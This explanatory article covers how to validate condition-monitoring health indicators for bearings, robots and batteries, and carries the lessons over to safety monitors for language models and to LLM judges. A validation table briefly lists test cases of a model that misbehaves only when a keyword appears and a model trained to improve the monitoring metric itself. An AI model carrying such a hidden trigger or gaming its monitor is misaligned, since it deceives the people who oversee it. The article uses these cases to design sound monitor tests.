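A calibrated monitor must still be shown to work on machines or models that were not used to calibrate it. Engineers have standard scores for judging a health indicator, but most measure only the shape of its curve over a machine's life, so an indicator can score well without tracking the damage.

### The usual scores

Let h₁, …, h_K be the readings of a health indicator over the life of one machine. Four scores are common:

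monotonicity = |number of rises − number of falls| / (K − 1)

trendability = |correlation of the readings with time|

prognosability = exp( −σ(h_K) / μ(|h_K − h₁|) )

robustness = average of exp( −|hₖ − h̃ₖ| / |hₖ| )

In the formula for prognosability, σ is the standard deviation and μ the mean over several machines. In the formula for robustness, h̃ₖ is the value of a smoothed curve at reading k. The best possible value of each score is 1. Monotonicity is 1 when the readings only rise or only fall. Prognosability is high when machines fail at similar readings, so that one threshold works for all of them. If bearings start at 0 and fail at a mean reading of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, prognosability is exp(−0.2), or 0.82.

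Papers use these names for different formulas. Bajarunas and colleagues describe "trendability" as how similar a fleet's curves are, but their formula is the rank correlation of one machine's readings with time. Sun and colleagues use the ordinary correlation, after smoothing the readings. In *Geometric Attractor Monitoring*, a study of factory robots, Bonsergent-Brachet, Read and Abboud (2026) call the rank correlation "monotonicity" and the ordinary one "temporal correlation".

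The choice of formula matters for an indicator that peaks. Suppose the readings are 1, 2, 4, 7, 6 and 3. They rise three times and fall twice in five steps, so monotonicity by the first formula is 1/5, or 0.2. With five steps and no ties, that is the lowest score possible. The correlations are much kinder to the same curve:

| Formula | Names in use | Score for 1, 2, 4, 7, 6, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises minus falls | Monotonicity | 0.2 |
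| Rank correlation with time | Trendability, monotonicity | 0.6 |
| Ordinary correlation with time | Trendability, temporal correlation | 0.58 |

Readers therefore need to know which formula produced a monotonicity score of 0.6 before comparing it with a score from another paper. Bajarunas and colleagues misprint the first formula, putting the absolute value inside the sum, which would give a score of 1 to any curve without ties. They report scores as low as 0.05, so they presumably calculated the scores correctly.

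### How a useless indicator gets a high score

The running sum of the six readings is 1, 3, 7, 14, 20 and 23. Its monotonicity is 1.0, but it adds no information to the original readings. Any running sum of positive numbers gets the same score, whether the machine is sound or failing. A clock also scores 1.0 and correlates perfectly with time by either formula, even though it doesn't measure the bearing's condition.

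Conversely, an accurate indicator can score badly on monotonicity. Bajarunas and colleagues worked with simulated aircraft engines whose true health was known. The true health had a monotonicity of only 0.50, presumably because the simulation allows maintenance between flights to improve an engine slightly. If no two consecutive values were equal, true health moved against the main trend in a quarter of the steps. An estimate with a perfect monotonicity score would have moved in the wrong direction in all of those steps.

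Counting rises and falls also gives a tiny change the same weight as a large one, so noise dominates when readings are frequent. Sun and colleagues scored eight indicators on a bearing recorded every ten seconds. Even after smoothing, the best indicator had a monotonicity of 0.069 and RMS had 0.006, though their correlations with time were 0.85 and 0.54.

Prognosability depends only on the first and last readings. Suppose the kurtosis of several bearings starts at 3, climbs above 70, and falls back to 6 ± 0.3 by the time they fail. Prognosability is exp(−0.1), or 0.90, but each bearing's kurtosis also passed through 6 on the way up, so a threshold of 6 would trigger the alarm near the beginning of the damage.

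The robustness score defined above depends on where the scale starts. A reading of 1 that lies 0.5 from the smoothed curve contributes 0.61. Adding 100 to every reading raises the contribution of the same deviation to 0.995. Bonsergent-Brachet and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the indicator's range, but then all 11 of their methods score between 0.92 and 0.95, so the score hardly separates them.

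They also had something that most such studies lack, a control group. Of their 21 robots, 16 ran for up to three years without a documented fault and five broke down on known dates. This allowed them to add a score for how well an indicator separates the two groups:

discriminability = 1 / (1 + s/Δ)

where s is the average standard deviation of the indicator on healthy robots and Δ is its average change on the robots that failed. Their preferred indicator scored 0.77. But if all the records were equally long, a clock running from 0 to 1 would have an s of 0.29 and a Δ of 1, and would score 0.78. The score compares the failed robots' change with the healthy robots' scatter and never asks whether the healthy robots changed just as much. A more direct comparison would use the change in both groups.

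The indicator developed by Bonsergent-Brachet and colleagues measures how often a joint's torque follows a pattern of three successive readings that was absent from its healthy period. Longer patterns improved the overall score, but almost none of them had appeared in the healthy period, so the indicator jumped to its maximum early and stayed there. The researchers kept the shorter patterns, despite their lower overall score, because those still showed the gradual wear.

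### Monotonicity and remaining life

If a monotonic indicator is a better guide to damage, it should help predict how long a machine has left. Muñoz Guitiérrez and Wotawa (2025), in *Optimized Spectral Fault Receptive Fields for Diagnosis-Informed Prognosis*, expected the goals of making indicators monotonic and predicting remaining life to support each other. They used public recordings of bearings that ran to failure, with 1.28 seconds of vibration from every minute. For each of four fault types, they added up the vibration near the fault's characteristic frequencies and subtracted a share of the vibration in a band around them. With sensors in two directions, this gave eight indicators. Three settings controlled how sharply each of the two bands cut off and how much to subtract.

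A genetic algorithm evaluated possible settings 7,750 times, aiming for a low error in predicted remaining life, a high rank correlation with time across the eight indicators, and smooth curves. It kept the settings for which improving on one goal meant doing worse on another. With these settings, highly monotonic indicators often predicted remaining life poorly, and the best predictors tended to have low monotonicity.

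The selection exaggerates this conflict. If one group of settings produces more monotonic curves and better predictions than a second, the algorithm discards the second unless its curves are smoother. The remaining groups will therefore tend to show a trade-off even if the two goals are unrelated across all possible settings. The predictor was also trained on only part of one bearing's record, so the result might not hold for other bearings.

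Monotonicity is probably an incomplete measure of how useful an indicator is for prediction. The indicator for the bearing's cage responded to wear from the start, but its curve was noisy and roughly triangular, which lowers its monotonicity. A predictor can still use a triangular indicator if other indicators or earlier readings show which side of the peak the bearing is on. When Muñoz Guitiérrez and Wotawa added the two previous values of each indicator to the predictor's input, its error on the training data fell by about half. A perfectly monotonic indicator can also be nearly useless if it changes too slowly. For example, if it rises by 0.001 a day but sound bearings differ from each other by 0.1, it takes 100 days of wear to match the difference between two new bearings.

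Bajarunas and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they could check their estimates against measured battery capacity. They trained on six batteries with evenly spread loads and tested on seven with mostly high or mostly low loads. The last column of the table shows how much each estimate reduced the error in predicted remaining life, compared with a model that had no health indicator.

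| Health indicator | Monotonicity | Error against measured capacity (%) | Improvement in prediction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error of an autoencoder | 0.76 | 9.5 | 19 |
| Supervised model | 0.71 | 6.4 | 28 |
| Autoencoder guided by a typical decline curve | 0.61 | 8.0 | 31 |
| Autoencoder guided by correlation with time | 0.41 | 9.0 | 23 |
| Measured capacity itself | 0.98 | 0 | 66 |

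The most monotonic of the four estimates had the largest error and helped prediction least. But when the test batteries had the same kinds of load as the training batteries, the most monotonic estimate was also the most accurate, with a score of 0.94 and an error of 3.1%. Monotonicity may therefore be a reasonable guide for choosing an indicator for familiar conditions but a poor one for new conditions, although four methods are too few to be sure.

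Being easy to forecast is another separate property. Sun and colleagues tested how well a model could forecast each indicator's future values, and two indicators that correlated strongly with time did badly. Doing well on this test doesn't show that an indicator measures damage, since a clock would do perfectly. An operator needs to forecast when the machine will fail, which requires a failure threshold set in advance. Sun and colleagues chose their thresholds from what they observed in the experiments, using 0.75 for two test bearings and 0.9 for the third.

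### Ground truth that shares no input with the metric

The scores so far are popular because they require only the indicator and the time. A stronger test compares the indicator with a separate measurement of severity. This measurement must not depend on the indicator's inputs, or the two will agree whatever the condition of the machine. For example, the Pronostia bearings count as failed when their vibration exceeds 20 g. Any indicator that includes peak vibration will be high at that moment because of how the experimenters defined failure.

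Opening the machine and measuring the pit avoids this overlap. Measuring debris in the oil also avoids it but gives a rougher guide. A monitor that reads a language model's activations can be checked against the model's answers. If the metric already includes a harmfulness rate, the check should use different requests and a different judge.

The ground truth also needs several levels of damage, because a metric that peaks at medium damage and then falls may still easily separate "healthy" from "faulty". To test whether the metric ranks damage by severity, an engineer needs measurements of small, medium and severe damage, preferably on more than one machine.

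### Holding out whole runs

Two recordings taken a minute apart on the same bearing are almost identical. If a researcher splits recordings at random into training and test data, a model can do well by recognising the bearing. The data from each machine or training run should therefore go entirely into either the training data or the test data, and some of the test data should come from conditions that the training data did not include.

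The aircraft engine results show how much this second requirement matters. When Bajarunas and colleagues mixed short, medium and long flights in both the training and test engines, their supervised model had an error of 8.2% against true health. When they trained it only on engines that flew short routes and tested it on the rest, the error was 22.8%. The ranking of the methods also changed. The autoencoder guided by correlation with time was slightly more accurate than the one guided by a typical decline curve in the first test (8.8% against 9.5%), but had twice its error in the second (34.2% against 16.6%). The equivalent test for a safety monitor is to hold out a whole dataset and a whole model. The trait-space monitor needed this test because it worked on one unfamiliar 14-billion-parameter model and failed completely on another.

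Confidence intervals should also treat the run as the unit, because checkpoints from one run resemble one another. If a run has 13 checkpoints and the errors at any two of them have a correlation of 0.8, the run is worth

13 / (1 + 12 × 0.8) = 1.2

independent checkpoints, and 36 such runs are worth about 44, although the table of results would list 468. A simple way to respect this is to draw whole runs at random with replacement, recompute the result, and repeat a few thousand times. When Bonsergent-Brachet and colleagues resampled their five failed robots this way, their preferred indicator had the highest prognosability in 96% of the samples. The intervals were nevertheless so wide that they advise treating the scores as indicative.

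A perfect result also needs a confidence interval. The trait-space monitor raised no alarms in 12 safe runs, but a monitor that wrongly flags 22% of safe runs would have a 5% chance of flagging none of 12. The uncertainty is larger than this suggests, because several of the runs used the same model or dataset.

### Comparing with the best single indicator

A combined metric takes more work to build and is harder to interpret than a single input, so it should perform noticeably better than the best input alone. For a fair comparison, the researcher must pick that input on the calibration data, because picking the best of 100 inputs on the test data would overstate its performance. The input must also get the same smoothing, baseline and threshold tuning as the combination, since a poor threshold would make the combination look better by comparison.

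A combined metric sometimes improves little on its best single component. In the comparison of 24 gear sets, NA4 alone detected 99% of the faulty readings. The honesty trait alone missed only two more of the dangerous checkpoints than all seven traits together. The combined metric should also be compared with elapsed time or the number of training steps. If it does no better than elapsed time, it has probably learned how long the test machines usually last.

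### False alarms at realistic fault rates

Faults are usually far more common in test sets than in ordinary operation. Suppose a monitor catches 98% of dangerous fine-tuning runs and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. On a test with 500 runs of each kind, it raises 500 alarms, of which 490 are real. The table shows the results when a provider applies the monitor to 10,000 customers' runs.

| Share of runs that are dangerous | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
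|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,900 | 100 | 98% |
| 1% | 98 | 198 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 200 | 5% |

The monitor is the same in every row. At a fault rate of 0.1%, staff who investigate each alarm will find nothing wrong 19 times out of 20, and they may well stop investigating carefully. The monitor could still be a useful first filter, since it reduces 10,000 runs to about 210 that need a full test.

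Frequent readings have a similar effect. With a reading every ten minutes, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per reading means about one false alarm a week on each bearing, and seven a day on a helicopter with 50 bearings. Waiting for several high readings in a row helps only if the errors are independent. A change in load that lasts an hour will raise all six readings taken during it. False alarms per machine per month are therefore a more useful figure than false alarms per reading.

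Lead time, which is how long before the event the alarm comes, means little without the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that is always in alarm has the longest possible lead time. Averages can also mislead. For example, lead times of 60, 60, 60 and 0 hours average 45 hours, even though one machine in four failed without warning. Whether a lead time is long enough depends on how long an operator needs to act, for example to obtain a spare part or stop a training run.

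### A combined indicator that stopped the test

Most bearing studies compute their indicator after the bearing has failed, when it is too late to see what condition the bearing was in at the moment of the alarm. In a 2026 experiment reported in *Early Fault Detection in Rotating Machinery via Multivariate Autoencoder-Based Indicator Fusion*, Jamil, Sudhakaran and colleagues stopped two of the tests when the alarm went off, then inspected the bearings.

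In one study, roller bearings ran at 250 revolutions per minute under loads of 85 or 95 kilonewtons. Each 30 seconds of vibration data gave six statistics, including RMS, crest factor and kurtosis, in each of 24 frequency bands. An autoencoder was trained on the healthy early part of each test to reconstruct these 144 numbers. The health indicator was its reconstruction error, expressed in standard deviations above the healthy average, with a warning at 5 and an alarm at 10.

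In the first two tests, the rig stopped under its usual rule, when vibration rose 1 g above its steady level. In the third and fifth, the researchers watched the combined indicator and stopped the rig by hand once it stayed above the alarm threshold. They left out the fourth test because the beginning of its data was missing.

| Test | Reason for stopping | Running time (days) | Time from alarm to stop (hours) | Damage |
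|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usual rule | 33 | 54 | Advanced spalling on one roller |
| 2 | Usual rule | 9 | 31 | Spalling on seven rollers and along the raceway |
| 3 | Combined indicator | 39 | 33 | Small marks on one roller |
| 5 | Combined indicator | 25 | 28 | Small marks on one roller |

The inspections are much better evidence than a monotonicity score. After both alarms that stopped a test, inspection found visible damage to a bearing, and the damage was slight even though the rig had run for more than a day after the alarm. In the first two tests, the alarm would have come 54 and 31 hours before the usual rule stopped the rig. An operator who needed 48 hours to get a new bearing would have had enough warning in only one of those tests.

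Nobody opened a bearing of similar age that had not set off the alarm, so it is unclear how often such a bearing would also have small marks on a roller. Two live alarms are too few to give a reliable estimate of the false-alarm rate. Jamil and colleagues compared their indicator with the rig's usual rule, but not with the best of the indicator's 144 inputs. Kurtosis in one high-frequency band might have given the alarm just as early. The raw recordings are public, so other researchers could check this. The rig stopped at the first sign of damage in the third and fifth tests, so those tests can't show whether the indicator would have kept rising.

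### Late damage, recovery and a new baseline

A metric that peaks can look good on average. If severity goes from 1 to 6 while the readings are 1, 2, 4, 7, 6 and 3, the rank correlation between them is 0.6. Over the last three readings alone it is −1. Researchers should therefore report the relationship separately for severe damage, and add tests in which they know what the metric ought to do:

| Deliberate test | Severity | Correct response |
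|---|---|---|
| Badly worn bearing with no earlier readings | High | High from the first reading |
| New bearing in the same machine | Back to zero | Returns to baseline |
| Heavier load on a sound bearing | Unchanged | No change |
| Misaligned model retrained until separate tests find it safe | Reduced | Falls |
| Model that misbehaves only when a keyword appears | High | Stays high |
| Model trained to improve the metric itself | Measured separately | Follows the separate measurement |

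A running sum fails the second test, and so does any model whose output can only move towards damage. The fifth test requires prompts with and without the keyword. The last test is for a score that keeps improving after real quality has started to fall.

A combined metric also has to be validated again when its baseline becomes outdated. If a factory reprograms a robot for a new task, the robot's healthy movements no longer match the old baseline, which Bonsergent-Brachet and colleagues name as the main limitation of their method. The operator then has to inspect the robot to make sure it isn't already worn, and collect a new baseline. For a language model, a new base model, chat format or judge can also make the old baseline obsolete. After recalibrating, the developer should check that the metric still responds to a model with known faults.

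### Judges as ground truth

Researchers can measure bearing damage with a microscope, but they usually rely on another model to rate the severity of a model's misbehaviour. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested how far such ratings can be trusted. They had GPT-4o-mini answer 300 requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance, and 56 requests related to violence, crime and similar harms. They translated each request and answer into five languages, then had six judges rate every version on six criteria, including whether the answer was safe.

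A translation should not change the verdict. To measure consistency, the researchers used raw agreement between the language versions and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters when a judge has a strong prior, meaning it leans towards one verdict regardless of the answer. A judge that called 95% of answers safe at random would agree with itself 90.5% of the time on a second pass, but its alpha would be about 0. The table gives the results for safety.

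| Judge | Advice, agreement (%) | Advice, alpha | Violence, agreement (%) | Violence, alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.3 | 0.46 | 94.7 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | none | 84.6 | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0 | 0.58 | 93.8 | 0.76 |
| Command A | 98.7 | 0.09 | 94.6 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.1 | 0.51 | 97.4 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.8 | 0.29 | 95.5 | 0.75 |

GPT-4o-mini has no alpha for advice because it evidently gave every answer the same verdict, and alpha can't be calculated when the verdicts don't vary. It had also written the answers it was judging. Command A agreed with itself 98.7% of the time, but this was hardly more than expected by chance. Alpha becomes unstable when almost every verdict is the same, so a low alpha doesn't prove that a judge is bad, but it does mean that these data can't show the judge to be reliable. To test reliability, a developer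 would need to add answers that people have already found to be harmful.

The judges also disagreed. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice as unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all, while the other judges accepted most of it. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked the judges whether the requests themselves were safe, the share of advice requests rated safe ranged from 13% for Gemma to 81% for Llama. These gaps come partly from different definitions of "safe", so averaging the judges' ratings would mix those definitions.

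Disagreement between two judges sets a lower limit on their error. If they give opposite yes-or-no verdicts on 20% of answers, and each answer has a correct verdict, then one judge is wrong on each of those answers, so their error rates add up to at least 20%. Both judges can also be wrong on the same answers, so agreement does not limit their error. A monitor trained on one judge's labels will reproduce that judge's errors, and testing it against the same judge will not reveal them.

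If people label a sample of the answers, a developer can correct the measured rate. Suppose the judge catches a share a of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share b of the harmless ones. A measured rate m then corresponds to a true rate of

(m − b) / (a − b).

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.1, measured rates of 24% and 17% become 20% and 10% after correction, so harm has halved although the measured rate has dropped by less than a third. The correction is valid only while a and b stay the same. If training makes answers shorter or less coherent, b may change from one checkpoint to the next, and a correction based on early answers could create a trend or hide one, so the human labels need to cover early, middle and late checkpoints. People disagree about subtle cases, so at least two should label each answer.

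### A validation protocol

The following steps apply to a bearing or a language model, with a run meaning either one machine's life or one course of training.

1. State whether the metric is meant to detect a problem, grade it or predict when it will become serious. Define the event that should trigger an alarm and the lead time that the operator needs.
2. Choose a ground truth that shares no inputs with the metric, and estimate its error by having two people inspect the same parts or label the same answers.
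3. Collect sound runs as well as failing ones. Include severe damage, real recoveries, and harmless changes in load or training data.
4. Divide the data by whole runs. Keep at least one dataset and one machine or model entirely for the final test.
5. Use only the calibration runs to choose the inputs, weights, smoothing and threshold, then fix them. Choose the best single indicator from the same runs.
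6. Apply everything to the held-out runs once. Compare the combined metric with the single indicator and with elapsed time.
7. Plot the metric against severity, and report the relationship separately for early and late damage. Give monotonicity and similar scores only as descriptions of the curve, with their formulas.
8. Report missed events, false alarms per machine per month or per training run, and every lead time. Calculate intervals by resampling whole runs.
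9. Recalculate the share of alarms that would be real at the fault rate expected in use.
10. Run the metric alongside the existing procedure before relying on it. Inspect some systems that set off the alarm and some of similar age that did not, without telling the inspector which is which.
11. After a change of load, task, model, training method or judge, confirm independently that the system is sound, record a new baseline, and repeat the test on a known fault.
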